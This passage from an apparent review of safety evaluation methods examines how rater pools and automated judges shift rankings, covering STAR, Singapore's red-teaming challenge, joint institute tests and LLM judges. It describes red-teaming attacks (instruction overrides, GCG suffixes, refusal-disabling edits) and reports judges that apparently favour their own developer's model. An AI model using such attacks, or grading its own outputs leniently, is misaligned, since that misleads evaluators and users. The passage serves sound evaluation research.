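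MultiPref identifies each rater, so researchers could settle the question by splitting the existing pools into random halves. About half of the pairs would then have one expert in each half.

An early test on Chatbot Arena shows why this baseline matters. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper describing the site, two Berkeley graduate students rejudged a sample of visitors' votes. The table gives GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against two weaker models.

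| Opponent | Site visitors | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The visitors and both experts ranked GPT-4-Turbo first. The visitors and expert 1 judged that GPT-3.5-Turbo did better against it than Llama-2-13B did, but expert 2 judged that it did worse. The implied order of the two weaker models therefore differed between the experts, but not between expert 1 and the visitors. Expert 2's two win rates are only 2.5 points apart, so the reversal may well be due to chance.

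The test also found some signs of a real difference between experts and visitors. The two experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of the Llama comparisons, but one agreed with the visitors on only 72.8% and the other on 77.8%. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of this gap to visitors who overlooked factual errors. The experts had instructions to check facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison, so they differed from the visitors in their task as well as their training. On the GPT-3.5-Turbo comparisons, however, one expert agreed with the visitors more often than with the other expert.

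### The safety ratings already in MultiPref

MultiPref could support a safety version of Jha's study because its raters, according to *ResponseRank*, judged which answer was less harmful separately from which they preferred overall. Raters have reason to disagree on some of the prompts. For example, when a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one model listed some and the other replied that physical discipline is never acceptable. Zhang and colleagues classified 16% of the disagreements in their sample as matters of safety, and 20% as a choice between two different refusals.

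Ranking the six models separately by the experts' and the crowdworkers' harmlessness votes would show whether their order also stays stable on safety. The result might be noisy, because most of the prompts come from ordinary use. In HUMAINE, 65% of the safety comparisons from ordinary conversations ended in ties. Ties make up only 26% of MultiPref's overall votes, but the share could be much higher for harmlessness.

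### How many raters a stable order needs

A small panel can produce a precise ranking that no longer holds when one rater is removed. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate eight language models on how well their emojis captured the emotion of a sentence. This is not a safety task, but the design is unusually complete because each person rated all eight models on all 290 sentences.

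| Raters | Top model | Rank of Claude-3-Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Gemma-3-27B | 3rd |
| Without rater 1 | Claude-3-Haiku | 1st |
| Without rater 2 | Gemma-3-27B | 4th |
| Without rater 3 | Mistral-Large | 8th |

Removing one rater changed the winner in two of the three cases, not in all three as stated in the abstract. In a standard analysis, which treats these three raters as the only ones who matter, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat instead treated the raters as a sample from a larger population, no pair did.

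Much of the instability came from raters' different preferences for emojis. One rater gave clearly higher scores to models that used more emojis, another gave them only slightly higher scores, and the third showed no such preference. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs with the same number of emojis, Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth place to first.

They then used generalizability theory to estimate how many raters a reliable ranking would need. Averaging over raters divides the interaction variance by the number of raters, while adding sentences leaves it unchanged.

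With three raters and 290 sentences, the reliability was 0.336. The published figures imply that adding unlimited sentences would raise it only to about 0.35. Reaching 0.8, a common standard, would take 27 raters with the same 290 sentences.

Even the estimate of 27 raters is optimistic, because it appears to treat the whole observed spread between the models as real. The usual method first subtracts the spread that disagreement between raters would create. Here the result would be negative, because that disagreement was larger than the observed differences between the models. The study therefore can't rule out that the eight models are equally good, in which case no number of raters would produce a reliable order.

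Pandita and colleagues ran simulations based on actual safety labels from DICES. With 1,000 ratings in total, the best design was 40 raters on each of 25 conversations. When raters' habits carried over from one conversation to the next, the best design was 100 raters on each of ten conversations. These results are for mean absolute error, which takes into account how the ratings of a conversation divide between "safe" and "unsafe" rather than only the majority. The true optimum may be higher than 100, since that was the largest number of raters they tried.

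Ten conversations would still be a poor safety test. The worse model in the simulation differed only by random changes to its responses, which would show up in almost any ten conversations. Real models may fail on self-harm but not on fraud, and ten conversations could miss one of these topics completely. The best number of raters also depends on the measure. For the accuracy of the majority label, it was 40 whether or not habits carried over, but detecting the difference between the models took 5,000 ratings. When the models were more similar, with 20% of responses changed instead of 30%, even 50,000 ratings were not enough for that measure if habits carried over.

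The largest of these studies, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), concerns speech rather than safety. Anand, Sankar and colleagues collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven speech generators from 1,915 people in India. Reaching a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 with the full ranking took about 100 raters for seven systems and about 200 for five. With 200 raters, both sets of systems needed about 1,000 sentences.

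The ranking of five systems needs more raters than the ranking of seven because the threshold is stricter for a short list. Swapping two neighbors lowers the correlation to 0.96 in a ranking of seven and to 0.90 in a ranking of five. The seven-system ranking can therefore pass with one such error, while the five-system ranking has to be perfect.

These figures are probably too low for a close safety leaderboard. The speech systems' win rates ranged from 19% to 70%, with an average gap of 8.5 points, about twice the average gap on Jha's leaderboard. The smaller samples also came from the same group of raters as the full ranking, and only 114 of the 1,915 were over 40. A sample of 200 could therefore reproduce the full ranking and still poorly reflect older listeners' preferences.

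The number of raters a leaderboard needs depends largely on the gap between models' scores. Suppose raters' personal preferences for one model over another have a standard deviation of 17 points, as MultiPref would imply if personal taste explained all of the 1.6 points left over above. With unlimited items, keeping the chance of putting two models in the wrong order below 5% would take about 50 raters for a gap of four points, 200 for two points and 800 for one point. Twenty models spread evenly over Jha's range would be about one point apart, so even with 800 raters, about one of the 19 neighboring pairs would be in the wrong order.

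## Red teaming with matched and national panels

In red teaming, a population can affect a safety score by writing the attacks or by judging the model's answers. New attacks, such as the country-specific prompts in XL-SafetyBench, can change how models rank even if all raters agree.

Researchers can separate the effect of who writes the attacks from the effect of who judges them only if both populations judge both sets of attacks. Suppose American judges find that a model fails on 20% of American attacks and 26% of Korean ones, while Korean judges find 28% and 34%. Switching from American to Korean judges adds 8 points, and switching from American to Korean attackers adds 6. If each country had judged only its own attacks, the researchers would see 20% and 34% and couldn't tell how much of the 14-point difference came from either source.

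### STAR: matching raters to the targeted group

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind varied both who attacked a model and who judged the results. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a single proprietary model, each trying to make it break one rule of a content policy. A group of 286 annotators and arbitrators judged the results. Many people did both jobs, so there were 313 participants in all. They all lived in the United States, and all the attacks were in English.

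Each attacker's instructions named the rule to test and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group were to write half of the attacks on it. Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". Doctors and other medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, the researchers normally used in-group raters, who belong to the group under attack, but also collected some ratings from outsiders for comparison.

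| Rule | In-group raters who found it broken | Out-group raters who found it broken | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 40% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.33 |
| Both combined | 45% | 38% | 0.01 |

The combined out-group figure is doubtful. The paper also gives it as 39% and 30% elsewhere. If the row covers only these two rules, none of the three figures can be right, because a combined rate can't be lower than both of its parts. A rate of 40% or 41% would shrink the combined gap from seven points to four or five. The ten-point gap for hate speech is more reliable, since the paper's other table has nearly the same figures.

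In-group and out-group raters also differed in what they objected to. When Weidinger and colleagues read a sample of the annotators' reasons, they found that in-group raters more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Out-group raters seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge something hateful the user had said, and more willing to excuse a reply because it contained a refusal or a disclaimer.

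Matching made less difference to the attacks. In-group attackers got the model to break some rule in 41% of conversations, against 35% for out-group attackers (p = 0.10). On the rule they had been told to test, in-group attackers succeeded slightly less often (26% against 29%, p = 0.30). The first result implies a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 13 points for the difference, so the study can't rule out a sizeable advantage for in-group attackers, but it is only weak evidence of one.

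Matching the judges also makes it harder to compare targeted groups. Weidinger and colleagues report that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of color than about white men. But members of each of these groups judged most of the conversations targeting their own group. In DICES, white men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", so some of the difference in STAR could come from the judges. Some panels were also small. Only about 23 participants (7%) were Asian, and the researchers missed their recruitment targets for Asian men, Hispanic men and non-binary people.

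### Arbitration

When the two annotators were at least two steps apart on the scale, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both annotators' written reasons, then gave their own rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings. Most arbitrators agreed with parts of each argument, and few simply took a side. They often focused on the meaning of a word in the rule, such as whether a story that depicts prejudice "promotes" it.

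The two-step threshold misses some conflicts. "Probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are opposite verdicts but only one step apart, so a conversation with those two ratings doesn't go to an arbitrator. This could matter when comparing models, because most disputes about a model that gives many borderline answers will stay unresolved, while disputes about a model with more blatant failures will get a third opinion.

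Arbitrators don't provide a second population either, because the matching rules also apply to them. A dispute between two Black women about an attack on Black women goes to a third Black woman. She has read the first two raters' arguments, so her rating is not independent of theirs. Measures of agreement within a pool should therefore use only the first two ratings.

### What a ten-point shift would do to two models

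STAR tested only one model, so it can't show whether a safety ranking changes with the raters. It is also weaker evidence about raters than its size suggests, because most conversations had only one kind of rater. Only in-group raters judged 59% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, only out-group raters judged 24%, and both judged 17%. The gap between the groups therefore comes mostly from ratings of different conversations, and some of it may reflect the conversations rather than the raters. Weidinger and colleagues don't report the gap for the 17% that both groups judged, which would be a fairer test. Their significance tests also treat the ratings as independent, although the average annotator gave nearly 60 of them, so a few unusually strict people could have a large effect on the results.

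Even if the ten-point gap for hate speech is real, it would reverse a ranking only if its size differed enough between models. In a hypothetical case, out-group raters find hate speech in 34% of model A's conversations and 40% of model B's, so A ranks as safer. In-group raters find it in 44% of A's conversations, ten points more. They would rank B as safer only if they found it in less than 44% of B's.

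| Increase for A | Increase for B | A, in-group raters | B, in-group raters | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 44% | 50% | A |
| 10 points | 6 points | 44% | 46% | A |
| 10 points | 4 points | 44% | 44% | Tie |
| 10 points | 0 points | 44% | 40% | B |

The order reverses if B's increase is below four points. If A had started more than ten points ahead, B could overtake it only if in-group raters judged B more leniently than outsiders did.

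The annotators' reasons suggest why the increases might differ between models. Suppose model A fails mainly by repeating stereotypes alongside a disclaimer, and model B fails mainly by letting a user's hateful remark pass. In-group raters would probably judge A much more harshly than outsiders would, and B about as harshly or less so. That would be an interaction between rater pool and model, but STAR can't show how large it is in practice.

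The effect would also be smaller in a broad safety score. If hate speech made up a tenth of a test, ten extra points on A's hate-speech rate would raise its overall rate by one point, too little to overturn a six-point lead.

A study would have to be large to detect such an interaction. With 1,000 conversations per model for each pool, one rating per conversation and failure rates near 40%, the standard error of the difference between the two models' shifts would be about three points, so a six-point interaction would be barely detectable. Having both pools judge the same conversations would make an interaction easier to detect.

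### Singapore's red teaming challenge

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts on language and culture from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in chatbots. Another 308 people took part online. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) lists four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages. Participants from each country tested three of the four models under codenames. The organizers chose each country's three partly by which languages the models supported.

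The experts first picked the biases that mattered most in their own countries, such as caste in India and physical appearance in South Korea. They then wrote everyday requests, once in English and once in a regional language, and flagged the answers they considered biased. An annotator accepted or rejected each flag. Each country had its own annotator for the regional language, and IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English answers.

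In the in-person event, participants flagged answers they thought were biased, and annotators accepted 67.2% of the 1,380 flagged in regional languages and 49.2% of the 829 flagged in English. These figures, which IMDA calls success rates, measure how often annotators agreed with participants, not how often models gave biased answers. A model that gave one biased answer in a thousand could have a success rate of 100% if participants flagged only that one. IMDA still treats the difference between the two rates as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it adds that participants' language skills affected the result.

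The 18-point difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the judges changed along with the language. A Thai annotator may recognize a Thai stereotype that staff in Singapore would miss, or may be more willing to accept a compatriot's complaint. In either case, the gap could appear even if the models behaved the same way in both languages.

The types of bias also came out in a very different order.

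| Type of bias | Accepted, English | Accepted, regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Socio-economic | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Specific to one country | 44.3% | 77.3% |

Nine of the ten pairs of categories switch places, which gives a Kendall's τ of −0.8. Many of the gaps could be sampling error, and the ranking covers types of bias rather than models. Still, the order nearly reversed within a single event when prompts, language and judges all changed together.

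Nobody can tell from these results whether the nine countries would have ranked the models differently, because IMDA breaks the results down by language and type of bias, not by model. IMDA also warns that the exercise was not a like-for-like comparison, because participants gave each model different prompts.

It was also sometimes unclear what should count as a failure. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar, and a participant flagged the answer for ignoring the rest of the country. IMDA's report suggests that penalizing the answer may be unwarranted, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Some annotators disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" in such cases and wondered whether a sliding scale would work better.

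IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next edition, which had more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. That edition tested whether AI apps leak data, so it can't serve as a repeat of the first.

### Joint tests by national institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members were set up by governments to test advanced models, has published three joint tests. The first, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, was a pilot with one model, so it could not produce a ranking.

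The second test comes closer to what a comparison of national panels needs. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. It used translations of the same prompts, up to 699 per language, whereas almost no prompts in Pluralis appear in more than one country. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore's institute ran the models, and each institute's annotators judged the answers in one to three languages.

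The report doesn't identify which model is A and which is B. On average, human annotators found 85.1% of model A's answers acceptable and 73.7% of model B's. In every language, A scored above 80% and B above 60%. These minimums don't establish that A led in every language, since B could have outscored it in some.

The more detailed figures show how much the gap could change. The Japanese section, which labels the models 1 and 2, gives the success rate of attempts to override instructions.

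| Language | Model 1 | Model 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.3% | 23% | 3.3 points |
| Japanese | 63.7% | 33% | 30.7 points |

Switching to Japanese hurt model 1 far more than model 2, which widened model 2's existing lead. The same interaction between language and model would have reversed the ranking if model 1 had been slightly ahead in English. On another set of 400 Japanese prompts, the human annotators also favored model 2, judging 30 of its answers unacceptable, compared with 81 of model 1's. In Korean, too, model B was more vulnerable than model A to attempts to override its instructions.

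Most of the variation between languages seems to come from the models. English answers and their counterparts in other languages sometimes received different verdicts, and Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of these cases to real differences between the answers. Differences between raters explain some of the rest. In one case, the English and French answers had similar content, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

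These panels are a weak basis for conclusions about national populations. Canada's institute, for example, judged the answers in Cantonese and Farsi. The Cantonese annotator applied the law and norms relevant to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright, so a prompt designed to test copyright protection no longer did so. One person judged all the Farsi answers. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed and sometimes changed their own verdicts on a second reading.

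The annotators of the Japanese answers could also see which model had written each answer and what the automated judge had decided. Annotators who trust one developer more than another might be more lenient towards that developer's model. This would look like a pool-by-model interaction even if they would have judged unlabelled answers the same way as other pools. Japan's institute recommends hiding this information in future.

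The shared instructions also limit what the panels can show about values. Singapore's institute wrote the annotation guide for all the languages. Under that guide, the Cantonese annotator had to accept a reply that gave real help with spreading fake news about a public figure, because the reply also included a warning. The annotator thought this was questionable, but the label doesn't record that opinion. Panels that follow one guide closely might agree on a ranking that some of them would reject under their own standards.

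In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined this division of labor across all three joint tests. They distinguish authority over the framework, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from authority over content, such as tasks and translations. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, moved from annotating answers to designing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. A country can therefore supply raters without helping to decide what they are asked.

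The third test covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared a large closed model with a smaller open one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. Human annotators, again with automated verdicts available, decided whether an agent passed. Seah and colleagues say their main aim was to improve testing methods, not to measure the models.

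A pass in this test means something different from an acceptable answer in the previous one. An agent passes a malicious task by refusing it, but fails a harmless task if it refuses outright. The overall rank of an agent that refused everything would therefore depend on how many tasks of each kind the test contained, regardless of who judged it.

### When attack success rates are comparable

The percentages reported by these exercises measure different things. STAR's 45% is a share of conversations, Singapore's 67.2% is a share of answers that participants had already flagged, and the institutes' 85.1% is a share of answers to a fixed set of prompts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates have a similar problem, even when the rates being compared look more alike than these do.

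They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, α, defined by a criterion for what counts as a bad answer, a distribution of the harmful goals that attackers pursue, and the conditions under which the attackers work. In a real test, a judge applies the criterion and a finite set of prompts represents the distribution. Changing the population of attackers can therefore change the distribution of goals, while changing the population of judges can change how the test applies the criterion, or even the criterion itself.

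Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence: the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a study that counted one method as successful if any of 392 answers to a prompt was harmful, but gave a rival method only one answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the first way of counting gives a success rate of 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹²) and the second gives 1%, even though the model is equally safe in both cases.

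The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its own α. A poor choice of prompts can make this condition fail. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about politics from another study. They found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly be allowed for two. A high "attack success rate" on such prompts may show only that a model answers legitimate questions.

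Judges can violate it too, if they make different errors on different models. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two models each give bad answers half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first model's bad answers and wrongly flags 16% of its good ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model. Collecting more answers wouldn't remove the gap, because 46% and 60% are the rates that an unlimited sample would approach.

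If researchers know, for each model, the share of bad answers that the judge catches (TPR) and the share of good ones that it wrongly flags (FPR), they can recover α:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 for the first model and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 for the second, or 0.5 in both cases. The correction requires trusted labels for a sample of each model's answers, so someone still has to decide whose labels to trust.

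That decision is harder when the judges come from different populations. If the criterion is a company policy that experts can interpret, a rater who departs from it has made an error. If "hateful" means hateful to the people targeted, each population may have its own criterion. Comparing one model's rate from a Korean panel with another model's rate from a German panel would then be meaningless. Both models could still be compared within either panel, but the two panels could rank them in opposite orders without either being wrong.

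STAR mixes the two approaches. Its annotators judged whether the model broke a company's rule, but Weidinger and colleagues also argue that the targeted group's judgment of offense is more legitimate than an outsider's. If the ratings are applications of the rule, the ten-point gap for hate speech means that at least one group misapplied it, but if they are judgments of offense, the gap may only mean that the groups have different standards. Some of the disagreement concerned the wording of the instructions, which supports the first interpretation, but the in-group raters' greater sensitivity to indirect references fits the second.

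Using the same automated evaluator for every model, as the benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT do, removes one source of inconsistent judging. It does not resolve the example of 46% and 60%, however, which already assumes a single judge. A ranking can largely survive errors that affect every model equally, as it did in the simulations for XL-SafetyBench, so Chouldechova and colleagues' two conditions are stricter than a ranking alone requires. The researchers also exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, since a single harmful answer can be worth knowing about however often it occurs.

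Later work has mostly built on the argument. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the argument as qualitative and tries to calculate how much evidence a red-team result provides and where more data would help. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines how differences between evaluators' definitions of harm affect published results.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model, which can be done with the Japanese data from the institutes' second test. On the 400 prompts mentioned above, the automated judge caught 41 of model 1's 81 unacceptable answers (51%) and 11 of model 2's 30 (37%), with no false alarms for either. This lowered the measured failure rate from 20.3% to 10.3% for model 1 and from 7.5% to 2.8% for model 2. Model 2 ranked as safer either way because the gap between the models was large. If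 both models had a true failure rate of 20%, the same detection rates would have made model 2 look about three percentage points safer. The difference between 51% and 37% could be chance, and the judge may have missed more unacceptable answers than were counted here, because the human annotators had seen its verdicts.

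## When automated judges replace the raters

Automated judges produced several of the rankings described so far, including the one in XL-SafetyBench, where GPT-5.2 scored the models. Researchers who use a judge still choose a rater population, but the choice is harder to see. The judge's labels depend on the human judgments in its training data, the instructions researchers give it, and the people whose labels they check it against. If developers find that a judge agrees with a panel of American graduates 85% of the time, they still don't know how often it would agree with a panel in Korea. In Pluralis, the developers tuned the judge on local raters' labels, so readers at least know whose judgments it should reproduce.

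### Whose labels a judge matches

In an early test, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, had five language models rate the 350 conversations in DICES-350 and compared the results with the ratings of 112 people. GPT-4's labels had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of people who called a conversation unsafe. The median human rater's correlation was 0.51, so GPT-4 was closer to the group's average than most individuals in the group were. The average of three randomly chosen people had a higher correlation, at 0.72.

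GPT-4 disagreed with the majority of raters on 48 conversations. It labeled 27 of them safe when most raters said unsafe, and in 17 of those the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. It labeled the other 21 unsafe when most raters said safe, and 15 of those involved a stereotype or a neutral reply to something hateful. The two kinds of disagreement nearly cancel, so the chatbot's unsafe rate would be only 1.7 points lower with GPT-4 as the judge. But they could reverse the ranking of two chatbots if one often gave advice and the other often repeated stereotypes, because GPT-4 would rate the first safer than the raters would, and the second less safe.

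Movva and colleagues also asked whether GPT-4 matched the ratings of some demographic groups better than others, but DICES was too small to tell. Among randomly chosen groups the size of the Latina group, correlations with GPT-4 ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, so only a very large difference would have been detectable.

Clearer evidence comes from tasks other than safety. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 open-weight models rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, then compared their ratings with those of different groups of people. When the prompt didn't name a group, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. For models trained to follow instructions, similarity to White raters was on average 0.047 higher than similarity to Black raters, on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is equivalent to moving 19% of a model's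 ratings one point further from Black raters' answers on a five-point scale.

Telling a model to answer as a member of a minority group tended to move its ratings further from that group's real ones, especially for offensiveness. A researcher without Black raters therefore can't assume that a model prompted this way will rate as they would.

The three automated judges that Jha tested on MultiPref's general-preference pairs also leaned toward one group, the crowdworkers.

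| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with the crowd | Difference | Choice reversed when the answers swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 23.7% |

The agreement figures cover only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Jha's planned main analysis uses all the pairs and finds differences of 2.2 to 4.3 points, with an interval that reaches zero for two of the judges. So the lean toward the crowd is less certain than it appears from the table.

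Its cause is unknown. Jha first thought that noise in the judges' verdicts was hiding part of the effect. In that case the most consistent judge should have shown the largest difference, but it showed the smallest, and Jha withdrew the explanation. The judges may instead have learned the crowd's preferences from training data that paid crowdworkers had supplied, but Jha could not test this.

The format of the verdict mattered more than the choice of rater pool. When Jha asked for a bare digit instead of a structured record, the judge gave the same verdict as before on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. The winner changed from answer A to answer B in 146 cases and from B to A in three. Neither this shift nor the lean toward the crowd would necessarily change the models' ranking.

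### Medical chatbots judged by each other

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) both measured safety and ranked models. It took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. An answer counted as safe if it acknowledged the gap, expressed uncertainty or asked a question, and as over-commitment if it was confident and ignored the gap. In one case the message broke off at "I'd like", and Grok 4.3 interpreted the user's blood lipid results anyway.

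Afrasyab, a physician whose company funded the study, was one of its three human raters and the only person who checked whether the shortened messages made sense as tests. Afrasyab reports no financial ties to the models' developers.

Four models answered all 50 messages, and the same four then judged all 200 answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge labeled as over-commitment.

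| Model judged | GPT-5.5 as judge | Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | Average without its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 22 | 33 | 36 | 30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 26 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 | 28 | 44 | 28 | 33 |

Opus comes first in every column. GPT-5.5 comes second when it is the judge, ties for second when Opus judges, and falls to third with Grok and last with Gemini. If each model's judgments of itself are left out, GPT-5.5 comes third. According to the abstract, this exclusion changes which model seems to over-commit least, but in the study's tables it changes only second place.

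Leaving out each model's own judge is slightly unfair to GPT-5.5, because it was the most lenient judge and only its own score loses the benefit of that leniency. GPT-5.5 labeled 14% of its own answers as over-commitment, while the other judges labeled 30% of them on average, a gap of 16 points. But GPT-5.5 was about five points more lenient than the other judges toward the other three models too, so general leniency leaves about 11 points of the gap unexplained.

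Across all four models, Afrasyab's test for same-provider preference gave p = 0.04. The test compares the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings. The real pairing showed the strongest effect, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04, the lowest possible with four models. The result for GPT-5.5 alone could still be due to chance. The study also can't show whether judges prefer their own developer's models or just a familiar style of writing.

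Dropping any one judge from the panel of four leaves the ranking unchanged, with Opus first, then Grok, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Using GPT-5.5 as the sole judge changes the ranking. Afrasyab argues that no other sole judge does, but using Gemini alone also changes it, moving Gemini's own model from last place to third. The order of Grok and GPT-5.5 is also fragile. They tie when the comparison includes only the clinical messages from which, in Afrasyab's view, the cut had removed something important.

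Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab then labeled 50 of the 200 answers without knowing which model had written them. The four automated judges rated between 66% (Grok) and 84% (GPT-5.5) of these answers appropriately cautious. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician, at 52%, but Grok was slightly stricter than the other clinician, at 70%. The gap between the two clinicians was 18 points, the same as the gap between the most lenient and strictest automated judges.

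Afrasyab suggests that both clinicians may be following defensible policies, one asking for details before giving any advice and the other giving conditional advice straight away. A developer who checked Grok's labels against only one clinician would conclude that Grok was too lenient or about right, depending on which clinician they chose. With only 12 or 13 answers from each model, the sample is too small to show whether the clinicians would have ranked the models differently.

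### Eight evaluators on the same red-team answers

*What Counts as Attack Success?* kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the evaluator. The 2,080 answers came from sending 520 harmful requests to two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using two kinds of attack. The eight evaluators, all taken from published red-teaming work, were a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and four sets of instructions for GPT-4o. The first author also labeled the 1,040 answers to one of the attacks, GCG, which adds a computer-generated string to the request.

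On the GCG answers, six of the eight evaluators put the two models within one percentage point of each other. The other two gave opposite results.

| Evaluator | Attack success, Llama-2 | Attack success, Llama-3 | More vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | Little difference |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | Llama-2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | Llama-3 |

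Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but it is poor evidence that Llama-3 is less safe. OpenAI Moderation flagged about 40 of Llama-3's answers, and 34 of those were harmless according to the human labels. Nearly all of the 34 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool scores the answer without seeing the request, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can look like dangerous content.

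The HarmBench classifier made the opposite kind of mistake. The published counts imply that it caught 17 of Llama-2's 22 harmful answers but only 10 of Llama-3's 26. Most of the Llama-3 answers it missed were misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. This is a real example of a judge making different errors on different models, a problem that Chouldechova and colleagues illustrated with invented numbers.

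The human labels also have limits, because they come from one person applying one guideline. Under that guideline, instructions for making a weapon count as harmful even if they wouldn't work, while fake news counts only if it could plausibly do harm. There were only 48 harmful answers in total, so a second annotator who disagreed about a dozen could noticeably change the comparison.

Larger differences survived every change of evaluator. The second attack disables a model's refusals by altering its internal processing. All eight evaluators rated it more successful than GCG, by 58 to 91 points.

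The paper also reviews 76 red-teaming studies and finds that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, 18 left it to the evaluator, and 23 gave none (a few studies fall into more than one group). Many published attack success rates therefore depend on standards that someone else chose for another purpose.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

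The same judge can also give very different scores when researchers reword its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge prompt, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used each version to judge six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests.

| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Rank, leaving ties aside |
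|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1st |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2nd |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 3rd or 4th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3rd to 5th |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 4th or 5th |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 6th |

DeepSeek's harmful rate almost triples between the most lenient and the strictest wording, but it ranks last under every wording. The average Kendall's τ between two prompts' rankings is 0.89, which for six models means slightly less than one reversed pair. In the published rates, only Sonnet and its two neighbors trade places, and the gap is less than two points whenever they do.

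The new wordings moved DeepSeek's rate by 24 points but GPT-4.1's by only two. The models' order stays the same because the stricter wordings raise the rates most for the models that already rank lowest, which widens the gaps. With another set of models, the same judge and prompts might change the order.

Zhang also randomly resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times. In 84% of these samples, whether Sonnet or GLM-5 ranked as safer depended on which of the 12 prompts was used. The same was true of GPT-4.1 and MiniMax in 52% of samples, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang's description of MiniMax's first place as stable. But the test is strict, because it counts a reversal even if only one of the 12 prompts gives a different order from the rest.

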